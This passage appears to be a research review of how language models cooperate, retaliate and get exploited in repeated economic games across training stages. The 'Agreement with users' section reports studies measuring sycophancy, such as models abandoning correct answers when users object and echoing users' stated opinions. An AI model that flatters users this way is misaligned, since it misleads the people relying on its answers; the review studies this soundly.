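The interest in visible history comes from an earlier study with the same first author. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven finished models play copies of themselves in four games for up to 500 rounds. They varied the visible history from 0 to 80 rounds and ran each combination three times. These are some of the cooperation rates, in per cent:

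| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Mistral 7B, prisoner's dilemma | 81.7 | 100 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 85.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, prisoner's dilemma | 2.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
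| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, trust game | 5.3 | 100 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 99.2 | 98.3 |

A typical model cooperated little when given no record of past rounds, most with a record of five rounds or fewer, and less as the record grew longer. Liu, Li and colleagues call this decline the memory curse and report it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. They call the other ten immune because, they say, cooperation stayed at 95% or more, but Qwen2.5 Coder dropped to 90% in the trust game when given a record of ten rounds.

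In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma 3, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen2.5 Coder cooperated in 100% of rounds at every history length from 1 to 80. Llama 3.3 did the same except at a length of five, where it cooperated in 99.9%. A long record therefore doesn't reduce cooperation if it contains only cooperation. But the five models had almost no defections to remember, so these matches don't measure how well cooperation would survive one.

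The content of the game record in the prompt matters more than its length. In the trust game, Liu, Li and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all except the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from 7% to 97% for Llama 3.3, from 2% to 88% for Llama 4 Scout and from 10% to 84% for Gemma 3. It rose less for GPT-OSS-20B, from 3% to 36%, and for Mistral 7B, from 35% to 45%. When the record contained 40 real rounds and 40 invented ones, Llama 4 Scout cooperated only 12% of the time and Gemma 3 only 11%.

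The models cooperated more with a partner who had a better record, which looks like reciprocity. However, the invented rounds showed both players cooperating, so a model could also have been repeating the moves attributed to it.

Liu, Li and colleagues also counted words in the reasoning that the models wrote before each move. In five models, words such as "risk" and "betray" were about as frequent with 80 visible rounds as with two, while words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer. The drop was 57% in GPT-OSS-20B but only 7% in Llama 4 Scout. They also compared the number of words about the future with the number about risk and past patterns. With 80 rounds visible, future-oriented words made up 50% of the total in the immune combinations and 34% in the others. The models' reasoning seems to have moved away from the benefits of cooperation more than it moved towards suspicion. But the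 change in vocabulary could also be a result of the behaviour, because two players stuck in mutual defection have less cooperation to write about.

Removing the written reasoning often weakened the curse. With 80 visible rounds in the trust game, Llama 3.3 cooperated 7% of the time when the prompt asked for reasoning and 100% when it asked only for a move, the largest gap at this history length. But GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still fell from 97% to 25% without reasoning, and Gemma 3 cooperated slightly more in the trust game when it did reason. Prompting a model to reason also differs from training it to reason.

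To test whether thinking ahead protects cooperation, Liu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 1,751 forward-looking passages of reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, this raised its cooperation from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, although it had trained on neither game. The researchers selected the passages by their language, regardless of the final move, but 98% of passages in this style ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned either to consider the future or simply to cooperate, and self-play gives the same result in both cases.

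The study could not show when in training the curse appears, because it included no base models. The Mistral 7B that it labels "base" is an instruction-tuned model that has not had the extra fine-tuning.

### What later training adds

Liu, Du and colleagues filled this gap by measuring the same effect at each training stage. The table gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when the visible history grows from two rounds to forty. Each figure averages the six two-move games.

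| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu 3 | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| **Mean** | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |
| **Standard deviation** | 3.9 | 5.5 | 6.4 |

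A longer history reduced cooperation in all fourteen instruction-tuned and preference-trained checkpoints, but clearly in only two of the base models. The decline was 9.8 points larger in preference-trained models than in base models, and 6.9 of those points were already present after instruction tuning. This is evidence against reward optimisation as the main cause, because instruction tuning uses no rewards.

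InternLM2 is the only family in which later training made the effect smaller. OLMo 3 is a different exception, because its decline was largest after instruction tuning, and preference training then reversed part of it. The averages are also uncertain because they cover only seven families. The standard deviations imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 13.7 points for the decline that instruction tuning adds, which barely excludes zero. The interval for the further 2.8-point decline from preference training includes zero.

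The effect also depends on the game. In the assurance game, cooperation fell more in base models than in instruction-tuned ones as the history grew. In all five games where the players have identical roles, it fell more in preference-trained models than in base models.

Part of the contrast arises because some base models cooperate almost regardless of events, so remembering more events can hardly reduce their cooperation. The base models of SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 cooperated at least 75% of the time at every payoff level in those five games, and usually more than 95%. In these three families, instruction tuning added an average decline of 10 points, compared with 4.6 in the other four. For the three, it would be as accurate to say that later training made the models responsive to the record as to say that it made a curse worse. Reciprocity requires some responsiveness of this kind,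 and a reciprocal player will defect when the record is unfavourable.

### How one withdrawal can lead to another

Liu, Du and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which one player defects and the other responds by cooperating less. That response then appears in the first player's record as evidence against the second, so the first player also cooperates less. If neither readily returns to cooperation, each player's record fills with defections that the player partly caused.

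A longer record could strengthen the loop because each defection stays visible for longer. Suppose a player defects whenever the record contains a defection by its partner. If the partner defects once by accident and then cooperates, the player will punish it for two rounds with the short record and forty with the long one. If the partner follows the same rule, it will respond with more defections, and the two will never return to cooperation, even with the short record. The models were less strict, so a short record gave them a better chance to resume cooperating.

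Two experiments support parts of this account. In the trust game, Liu, Li and colleagues paired two copies of the same model, one with a record of two rounds and the other with a record of 80. With Gemma 3, the short-record copy cooperated 38% of the time and the long-record copy 18%. When both copies had the short record, they cooperated 51% of the time, so the long-record copy was less cooperative and also appears to have reduced its partner's cooperation. In the other four models tested, the long-record copy also cooperated less than its partner, by 10 to 28 percentage points.

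Liu, Du and colleagues tested instruction-tuned and preference-trained checkpoints on the same saved rounds from earlier public goods games. They asked each model for one decision, with the record of those rounds either shown or hidden. When the prompt said that the game would probably continue, showing the record lowered contributions by 16 points in instruction-tuned models and 22 points in preference-trained ones. Hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which could explain some of the difference.

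When the prompt instead said that this was the final round, the record still lowered contributions by 16 and 12 points. A player who only wanted points would keep the money in a final round regardless of the record, so the models seem to respond to past behaviour at least partly for its own sake. But the result varied greatly between families, with standard deviations of 22 and 32 points.

### Whether base models are better cooperators

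With forty rounds visible, base models cooperated more on average than both later versions in every two-move game. The next table gives average cooperation rates in the five games where players have identical roles. In each cell, the first figure comes from the payoffs most favourable to cooperation and the second from those least favourable.

| Game | Base | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained |
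|---|---|---|---|
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 54% → 54% | 16% → 13% | 12% → 9% |
| Public goods | 60% → 57% | 43% → 34% | 42% → 31% |
| Common resource | 68% → 66% | 31% → 27% | 24% → 20% |
| Volunteering | 81% → 70% | 52% → 42% | 46% → 34% |
| Assurance | 87% → 87% | 81% → 75% | 85% → 76% |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the base models' average cooperation rates were between 50% and 60% and barely changed with the payoffs, but few individual models cooperated about half the time. In the public goods game, the base models of SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 contributed in at least 98% of rounds, while the OLMo 3 and Nemotron-Cascade base models contributed in at most about 20%. InternLM2's base model contributed in about 37% of rounds, and only Zephyr's, at 48%, was close to half.

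The three near-unconditional cooperators also account for much of the base models' lead. Without these families, the order in the public goods game reverses, with base models averaging 28%, instruction-tuned models 38% and preference-trained models 47%. Zephyr's contributions rose from 48% in the base model to between 84% and 91% after preference training. In the prisoner's dilemma, the remaining base models are still the most cooperative, but their lead is smaller. The averages, in the same order, are 23%, 16% and 13%, compared with 54%, 14% and 10% across all seven families.

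A model that cooperates about half the time may still be reciprocating. If two tit-for-tat players occasionally make the wrong move by mistake, in the long run they spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection. They therefore cooperate 50% of the time, the same rate as two players who choose by coin toss. Insensitivity to payoffs is also inconclusive, because tit-for-tat ignores payoffs.

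Comparing different games gives better evidence of indifference to incentives. InternLM2's base model cooperated between 35% and 46% of the time at every payoff level in all five games, though their incentives differ greatly. In the assurance game, joining is the best move if the other two join, while in the prisoner's dilemma defecting always earns more in a single round. SmolLM2's base model cooperated more than 99% of the time in these five games, but it is even harder to describe as a committed cooperator. In the traveler's dilemma, where both players do better with high claims, its average claim was only about 4% of the way from the lowest to the highest. A preference for one answer label, regardless of its meaning, could produce both results.

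Evidence from inside a related model also suggests a fixed inclination to cooperate. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the logit lens, which estimates the answer a model favours at each layer. In a prisoner's dilemma, the base version of Llama 3 8B leaned towards cooperation by layer 13, gave it a probability of about 99% by layers 27 and 28, and kept that preference to the end. The instruction-tuned version also leaned towards cooperation but shifted towards defection in the final layer. In this model, instruction tuning seems to have restrained a cooperative tendency created by pretraining. Llama 3.1 8B, the closely related base model of Tülu 3, cooperated in 81% to 93% of rounds in the three-player dilemma.

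Liu, Du and colleagues compared the three versions of each model more directly by giving them the same scripted histories. In these histories, everyone had cooperated, nobody had, only the model's own player had, or only its partners had. The researchers then told the model either that the current round was the last, or that there was a 99% chance of another round and it should maximise its long-run points.

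Base models' behaviour changed little between these prompts. The prospect of further rounds changed their cooperation by one point or less in the public goods, prisoner's dilemma, assurance and trust games, and raised it by 4 points in the volunteering game. In the common resource game, it increased restraint by 6 points in base models and 25 points in preference-trained models. In the traveler's dilemma, the same prompt lowered claims at every training stage, so mentioning future rounds does not always encourage cooperation.

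These results are evidence against strategic reciprocity in base models, where a player cooperates now to secure cooperation later. Base models might still show a simpler kind, where a player responds only to its partners' past behaviour. Comparing the record where only the partners cooperated with the one where only the model cooperated would measure this, but the reported averages combine all the records. The experiment that showed or hid real records did not include base models.

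Some base models do respond to their circumstances. The base models of InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade cooperated less when histories were longer, and OLMo 3's base model volunteered 83% of the time when volunteering reduced its payoff slightly but 30% when it reduced it a lot. The evidence is strong that SmolLM2's base model is indifferent to its circumstances and fairly strong that InternLM2's is indifferent to payoffs, but this does not extend to base models in general.

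Other research shows that base models can use the history of a game to predict what people do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with later versions from the same developers. Their data included ten-round games in which 195 people played against strategies derived from GPT-4. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game, the base model's predictions followed people's choices more closely in 81 of 94 valid comparisons. The later versions predicted better in one-shot games and in the first round of repeated ones, where there was no history to use.

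Shapira and colleagues interpret this as a difference between how people behave and how they ought to behave. People retaliate and hold grudges, and a base model learns these patterns from their writing, while later training shifts it towards approved or textbook answers. However, a model that predicts reciprocal behaviour does not necessarily reciprocate itself. It could also predict well by noticing that people tend to repeat their own moves, without considering what the partner did.

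*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a collection of psychology experiments with more than 208,000 participants. Base models predicted people's responses better than their instruction-tuned versions did in almost every comparison, though the average effect was small (0.11 standard deviations). In Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. The later models gave more predictable answers, but this does not fully explain the gap, because their most likely answers also matched people's less often.

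Binz and colleagues cover many kinds of task, so their averages are weak evidence about repeated dilemmas. They do show that further training need not make a model less human-like, because a model fine-tuned on human responses from earlier experiments predicted behaviour in new tasks better than its starting model did. The effect depends on the content of the training, and example answers written for an assistant are a poor guide to how people play.

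The base models that cooperate most often come closest to cooperating unconditionally, so these results do not show that base models are better reciprocators. Self-play also cannot show whether training for helpfulness makes a model easier to exploit.

### One decision and two hundred rounds

A single-decision test can give a misleading ranking of two training stages. Liu, Du and colleagues asked models for one move, with no history and no mention of later rounds, and compared the answers with the 200-round matches. Preference-trained models cooperated 2.7 points more often than instruction-tuned ones in the one-shot volunteering game, but 7.3 points less often in repeated play with forty visible rounds. In all seven model families, the difference shifted toward less cooperation by the preference-trained models in repeated play.

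The average difference also changed sign in two other games. Preference training was associated with 8.6 points more cooperation in the one-shot public goods game and 0.8 points less in the repeated one. In the common resource game, it was associated with 3.5 points more cooperation in the one-shot version and 7.1 points less in the repeated one. But in each game, two of the seven families moved in the opposite direction. In the prisoner's dilemma, preference-trained models cooperated less in both settings, by 1.7 points in the one-shot game and 4.2 points in the repeated one. In the assurance game, the difference hardly changed between settings.

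The feedback loop could explain why a more cooperative first answer does not always lead to a more cooperative match. A one-shot question measures something like an opening move, but the result over 200 rounds depends far more on what each copy does after a defection. Preference training may make the opening move more cooperative and the response to defection less cooperative, or the reverse.

### Seven stages of one model

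Developers often continue training after the preference stage. Liu, Du and colleagues followed Nemotron-Cascade through four more rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for following precise instructions, solving mathematical problems, writing working code and repairing software. They used slightly different payoffs for this comparison. The table gives average cooperation in the six two-move games, and the last column shows the change in percentage points.

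| Stage, in order of training | One-shot | 2 visible rounds | 40 visible rounds | Change from 2 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 57.8% | 60.9% | 54.5% | −6.4 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.0% | 56.4% | 45.8% | −10.6 |
| Human preferences | 50.6% | 58.6% | 38.7% | −19.9 |
| Instruction following | 66.1% | 67.6% | 55.9% | −11.7 |
| Mathematics | 63.4% | 69.1% | 57.5% | −11.6 |
| Programming | 59.9% | 63.1% | 55.5% | −7.5 |
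| Software repair | 60.4% | 64.7% | 54.3% | −10.4 |

After preference training, the model cooperated least when it saw a long history, and its cooperation fell most steeply as the history grew. The next stage, reinforcement learning on instructions, reversed much of both effects. By the end of training, the model cooperated almost exactly as often as its base version when it saw forty rounds, but its cooperation still fell more than the base model's as the history grew. The smallest added loss, 1.1 points, came after training on programming and is well within the variation between runs.

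The model cooperated more after the instruction-following stage, but its cooperation depended less on the payoffs. In the five games with identical roles and forty visible rounds, the preference-trained version had cooperated 12.6 points less at the least favourable payoffs than at the most favourable. This difference fell to 0.8 points after the instruction-following stage and returned to 12.8 points by the final stage, while average cooperation stayed well above its level after preference training. The rate of cooperation and its sensitivity to payoffs can therefore change separately, and a model's behaviour after preference training may be a poor guide to how the final version behaves.

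## Whether helpfulness training makes models cooperate with partners who exploit them

Developers train chat models to be helpful, and a player who is too accommodating in a repeated dilemma is easy to exploit. According to the helpfulness hypothesis, the first fact leads to the second. Instruction tuning and preference training reward agreeable answers, the habit carries over to games, and the model goes on cooperating with a partner who defects. Each step of the argument needs different evidence:

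| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness training rewards agreeable answers | More agreement in a model after the training than before it |
| The habit carries over to games | Models that give way to users also give way to other players |
| The model keeps cooperating after its partner defects | A high pCD that was lower before the training |
| A selfish partner gains | Higher earnings for a partner who defects than for one who cooperates |

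### Ten rounds against a defector

Suppose three players each face an unconditional defector for ten rounds with the standard payoffs. These are their expected scores:

| Player | Player's points | Defector's points |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 0 | 50 |
| Model that forgives half of all defections | 4.5 | 32 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 14 |

All three cooperate in the first round, which gives the defector 5 points and the player none. Tit-for-tat then defects in the other nine rounds, and each side earns 1 point per round. The forgiving model cooperates in an average of 4.5 of the last nine rounds, which adds 22.5 points to the defector's score and nothing to its own. In the other 4.5 rounds, each side earns 1 point per round.

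A partner who always cooperated would earn 30 points against any of the three. Steady defection earns more than that against the unconditional cooperator and slightly more against the forgiving model, but 16 points less against tit-for-tat. Against a player who forgives with probability q, a steady defector expects 14 + 36q points, which is more than 30 only when q is above 4/9. A model can therefore forgive fairly often without making steady defection score higher than cooperation.

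### Agreement with users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and affirm its user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts the usual explanation from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed preference data from Anthropic and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on successive checkpoints of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The table averages their results over the three models:

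| Kind of sycophancy | Base | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in the last two rows came with instruction tuning. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The measure in the first row is the closest to conceding under pressure, and it fell after instruction tuning.

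That fall is hard to interpret. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) cautions that a base model tends to continue whatever claim is most prominent in its prompt, which resembles sycophancy but has a different cause. A model may also change its answer less often because it holds the answer more firmly, and *Locating Sycophancy* argues that later training mostly affects this firmness.

Preference training can still pass on sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) trained OLMo 3 on preference data written by different pairs of teacher models. The student's sycophancy closely followed the difference in sycophancy between its two teachers, although no single example looked sycophantic. Helpfulness training therefore has no fixed effect on agreeableness, and the first step of the argument is better supported for instruction tuning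 than for preference training.

### From agreeing to conceding

There is much less evidence that agreement with users carries over to games. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) compared eight model families and found that the kind of task explained far more of the variation in yielding than the family did. If a model's tendency to yield varies so much between tasks in ordinary chat, it may not predict how the model behaves in a dilemma.

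It is also unclear whom a helpful model should help in a game. Training rewards answers that please the user, but in most of these experiments the user is the person who wrote the prompt, not the other player, and the prompt tells the model to earn points. A model that served its user well would retaliate against a partner who was lowering its score.

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) suggest that models may concede too early in negotiations because preference training gives them an incentive to do so. Their experiments compare two finished models under different negotiation rules, so they can't show whether early concessions come from this incentive or from poor reasoning.

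In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model often conceded too much when the other side resisted. After further training on negotiation, it rejected more bad proposals and made its concessions on points of little value to it. The excessive concessions are consistent with the hypothesis, but the study does not show that helpfulness training caused them.

Shapira and colleagues propose a related mechanism, in which preference training makes retaliation less likely because raters approve of cooperative and fair answers but not of retaliation. Some of their results are evidence against this. In one-shot games, the later versions' predictions of human choices were closer to the Nash equilibrium than the base models' predictions in 59 of 76 pairs. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection.

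### How an extortionate strategy secures a larger share

Unlike an unconditional defector, an extortionate strategy gives its partner a reason to cooperate, but it keeps most of the gains from cooperation. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies in 2012 as part of a class called zero-determinant strategies, which force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores.

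Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, used four of them as opponents. The strongly extortionate one opens with D and always defects after its partner defects. After its partner cooperates, it cooperates with probability 9/13 if it also cooperated in that round and 7/13 if it defected. These probabilities produce the following relation between average scores:

extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (partner's score − 1)

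Mutual defection gives each player 1 point, so for every point the partner gains above that level, the extortioner gains three. If the partner always cooperates and the extortioner cooperates in a share x of rounds, then x = (9/13)x + (7/13)(1 − x), which gives x = 7/11. The partner scores 3 points in those rounds and nothing in the rest, averaging 1.91, while the extortioner averages 3.73. The partner's gain above 1 is therefore 0.91, and the extortioner's is 2.73, three times as much.

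The mildly extortionate opponent uses a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3. The two generous opponents open with C and reverse the arrangement by measuring from the mutual cooperation payoff of 3. If the partner falls short of 3 by some amount, the strongly generous opponent falls short by three times as much, and the mildly generous one by 1.5 times as much. The probabilities that Jung and colleagues used imply these long-run averages, with the player's score first:

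| Opponent | Player always cooperates | Player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 1.91 and 3.73 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Mild extortion | 2.54 and 3.31 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Mild generosity | 3.00 and 3.00 | 1.57 and 0.86 |
| Strong generosity | 3.00 and 3.00 | 2.23 and 0.69 |

Always cooperating is the best long-run reply to all four, even though an extortioner earns more from it than the player does. Tit-for-tat soon falls into permanent mutual defection with the strong extortioner and averages a payoff of 1. Refusing to cooperate can make sense if the extortioner might offer better terms in response, but these opponents never change their probabilities. A model that keeps cooperating with them is exploited in that it gets the smaller share, but it earns more than a model that refuses.

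### The SODE results

Jung and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model played fifty matches of thirty rounds against each opponent. The prompt included the standard payoffs, the move labels C and D, the exact number of rounds and an instruction to maximise the model's own total score.

Reciprocity is measured in two ways. Regime discrimination is the rate of cooperation with the generous opponents minus the rate with the extortionate ones. The cooperation drop (pCC minus pCD) is how much less often a model cooperates after its partner has exploited it than after both have cooperated.

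| Model | Training | Regime discrimination | Cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instruction | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction | +0.07 | +0.14 |

The reasoning-trained models average +0.29 and +0.49, and the instruction-tuned ones average −0.03 and −0.07. Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models often show "passive compliance", a reluctance to retaliate that leaves them open to exploitation.

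The figures for individual models give this limited support. The instruction-tuned group has only two members, and Gemma retaliated slightly more than the reasoning-trained Olmo. Both measures are also differences, so a score near zero could mean that a model nearly always cooperates or nearly always defects. A player who always cooperated would score zero on both, even if that was the best reply to all four opponents.

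Llama's negative score fits the hypothesis least well. Its pCD can't be higher than 1, so a score of −0.28 means that its pCC was at most 0.72, and that it defected after at least 28% of the rounds in which both sides had cooperated. Llama was comparatively lenient with partners who exploited it, but it was not reliably agreeable.

Jung and colleagues also added a reminder that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total over the game. Qwen's regime discrimination rose from +0.53 to +0.80, while its cooperation drop barely changed, from +0.93 to +0.91. Llama's regime discrimination rose from −0.12 to −0.10, and its cooperation drop rose from −0.28 to −0.18. The study's summary labels these results as group results and lists them beside the group averages, which makes Llama appear to get worse although it improved slightly.

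Two further experiments in the study count against a general habit of agreeableness. In one-round games with a stranger whose record was hidden, the instruction-tuned models cooperated 20% of the time and the reasoning-trained models 60%, though the trial set included only ten such cases. When the prompt showed the stranger's reputation, both groups cooperated more with high-reputation strangers than with low-reputation ones, by 37 percentage points for the instruction-tuned models and 53 for the reasoning-trained models.

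In the other experiment, five copies of one model played ten-round matches with each other. The researchers told two of them to be forgiving and keep cooperating, and gave the other three no such instruction. Those three cooperated less than players in a group where nobody had the instruction when the model was Llama (11.5 points less) or Gemma (8.9 points less), and more when it was Qwen or DeepSeek. Llama and Gemma, the two instruction-tuned models, defected more when some of their partners were more forgiving, which is closer to exploiting others than to complying with them.

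### Moral framing and selfish partners

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in repeated dilemmas described in either neutral or moral terms. In the moral versions, cooperating meant respecting users' privacy, making a cleaning product safely or reporting earnings truthfully under a contract. Each opponent was a program that either always cooperated or always defected.

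All nine models cooperated more in the moral versions and earned less. GPT-4o's cooperation rose from 20% to 68%, and its relative payoff fell from 80% to 32%. The lower payoff follows directly from the higher cooperation, because the researchers scored each payoff on a scale from the worst to the best the model could have earned against its opponent's actual move. Cooperation always earns the worst and defection the best, so the two percentages must add up to about 100.

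The results for each opponent are more useful. This table gives cooperation rates in the versions of the prisoner's dilemma without a risk of bankruptcy. The first figure in each cell is the rate against the cooperator, and the second is the rate against the defector.

| Description | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% / 5% | 5% / 50% | 38% / 18% |
| User privacy | 40% / 75% | 47% / 62% | 100% / 25% |
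| Safe production | 62% / 80% | 57% / 62% | 95% / 37% |
| Contract | 100% / 7% | 100% / 52% | 83% / 10% |

Moral framing made GPT-4o much easier to exploit in two settings. In the production game, if 88 customers are buying, each company gets 44 when both cooperate and 30 when both defect. A company that defects alone gets 66. Because GPT-4o cooperated 80% of the time, a competitor who always defected would average about 59 customers, more than the 44 it would get if both cooperated.

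But GPT-4o was not simply giving way to its partner. In the privacy and production games, defection harms users or the environment, which a competitor's bad conduct does not excuse. In the contract game, where defection harms only the partner, GPT-4o cooperated fully with the honest partner and almost never with the dishonest one. Claude reciprocated in every setting, though a moral description raised its cooperation with the defector in the privacy and production games.

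In the neutral game, GPT-4o mini cooperated in half of its rounds against the defector but almost never with the partner who always cooperated. The defector could exploit it, but an agreeable habit would not explain why it defected against the cooperator.

Backmann and colleagues, citing earlier work by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, also mention that ethical constraints may leave models more open to exploitation by self-interested agents. Their own experiments vary only the prompt, so they show that moral language can leave a model open to exploitation by selfish partners, but not that training a model to be moral or helpful does.

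### Making one model more agreeable

In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) tested the link between agreeableness and exploitation more directly by changing the trait inside a single model, the instruction-tuned, 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. They used contrasting prompts to find a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeableness, then strengthened that pattern while the model played ten-round games.

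The steered model cooperated with an unconditional defector in a median of 44% of rounds, compared with a median of 0% for the original model. Its rate of retaliation against a partner who moved at random fell from 100% to 25%. Two agreeable players together served 60% fewer years in prison, the game's unit of loss, than two unsteered players. But agreeable players consistently did worst individually.

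In this game, each player serves one year if both cooperate and three if both defect, while a player who defects on a cooperator serves none. A player who always defects would average about 1.7 years a round against the steered model, compared with three against the original. The defector gains from the model's agreeableness but would serve even less time by cooperating, because the steered model almost always cooperated with cooperative partners.

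*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) similarly reports that Sakai and colleagues made GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 more cooperative by giving them agreeable personalities. These experiments support the claim that agreeableness makes models more lenient. They also weaken the case that ordinary training has already made them lenient, because the unsteered Mistral-Nemo, which had been trained to follow instructions, still retaliated every time in the median game.

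### Chat models that retaliate

Many other chat models retaliate at once. Four of the five that Pal and colleagues tested did so, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nearly always did so in Affonso's games. Developers trained all of these models to be helpful assistants.

Recent models can also recognise extortion. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), models from several families, including Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated more with generous partners than with extortionate ones. One model's stated reason for a defection was that a tit-for-tat response would protect it from further exploitation.

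Helpful models also do not always cooperate first. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen-30B often defected in the first round of two of the repeated games in *CoopEval* (2026). Liu and colleagues similarly compared training stages and found that preference training usually lowered cooperation in long repeated games.

This evidence rules out the strong hypothesis that helpfulness training generally produces models that can't retaliate, but not the weaker one that some training data make some models more lenient. Lower average cooperation doesn't rule out the weaker hypothesis either, because a model could defect more overall and still respond less to a partner's defections.

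### Other explanations for leniency

A model may keep cooperating because it makes poor use of the history. The SODE prompt listed the model's moves and its partner's moves separately, so the model had to match the two lists to work out what happened in each round. *M-CARE* (2026) reports matches in which Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 71% of the time. Both sides cooperated in 53% of rounds, both defected in 11%, and only one cooperated in 36%. Two players who each cooperated at random 71% of the time would produce these outcomes in about 51%, 8% and 41% of rounds. The similarity suggests that Llama's moves depended only weakly on its partner's, but doesn't explain why.

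If a model failed to use the history, its cooperation would fall by close to zero after a partner defected. That failure alone would not explain Llama's clearly negative score in the SODE experiments, which implies that the model responded to past moves in the wrong direction. Llama 3.3 70B also cooperated more after defection than after cooperation in Affonso's games, so small model size is not the whole explanation.

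Models may also cooperate because they generally prefer cooperating, or prefer the answer that stands for it. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing. A Qwen model cooperated in every round in both conditions, and a Llama model cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one. When partners change, they can't return the cooperation later, so these models were not cooperating for strategic reasons.

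The wording of the prompt also matters. In the contract setting, GPT-4o almost always lied to a dishonest partner in the prisoner's dilemma. In the related public goods game, it reported all its earnings to a partner who reported none. The prisoner's dilemma prompt listed "Report zero earnings" as an option, while the public goods prompt only asked for an amount. Backmann and colleagues suggest that listing defection may make it seem legitimate, although the games also have different payoffs.

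Small models can learn to tell partners apart, although some may lack the ability. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

### What a controlled test would vary

A controlled test would train several versions of one model on preference data that differ only in how strongly they reward agreement. The OLMo 3 experiments with different teachers already come close to this. Researchers could measure each student model's sycophancy in chat, then have it play against unconditional defectors, extortioners, tit-for-tat players and partners who move at random.

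The researchers would also need to vary who the partner is. If training teaches a model to please its user, the model should be more lenient when the prompt presents the partner as the user than when it presents the partner as an unrelated program. Each explanation makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Habit of agreeing | pCD rises with the reward for agreement, most of all when the partner is the user |
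| Failure to use the history | pCC and pCD are similar, and the model makes mistakes when asked about past rounds |
| Preference for one answer | Cooperation changes when the researchers swap the labels |
| Concern for third parties | pCD is high only when defection would harm someone outside the game |

Scripted histories would be enough to measure pCC and pCD, but the last step of the argument would still require live matches to test whether a selfish partner earns more by defecting than by cooperating.

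## What reasoning training does to reciprocity

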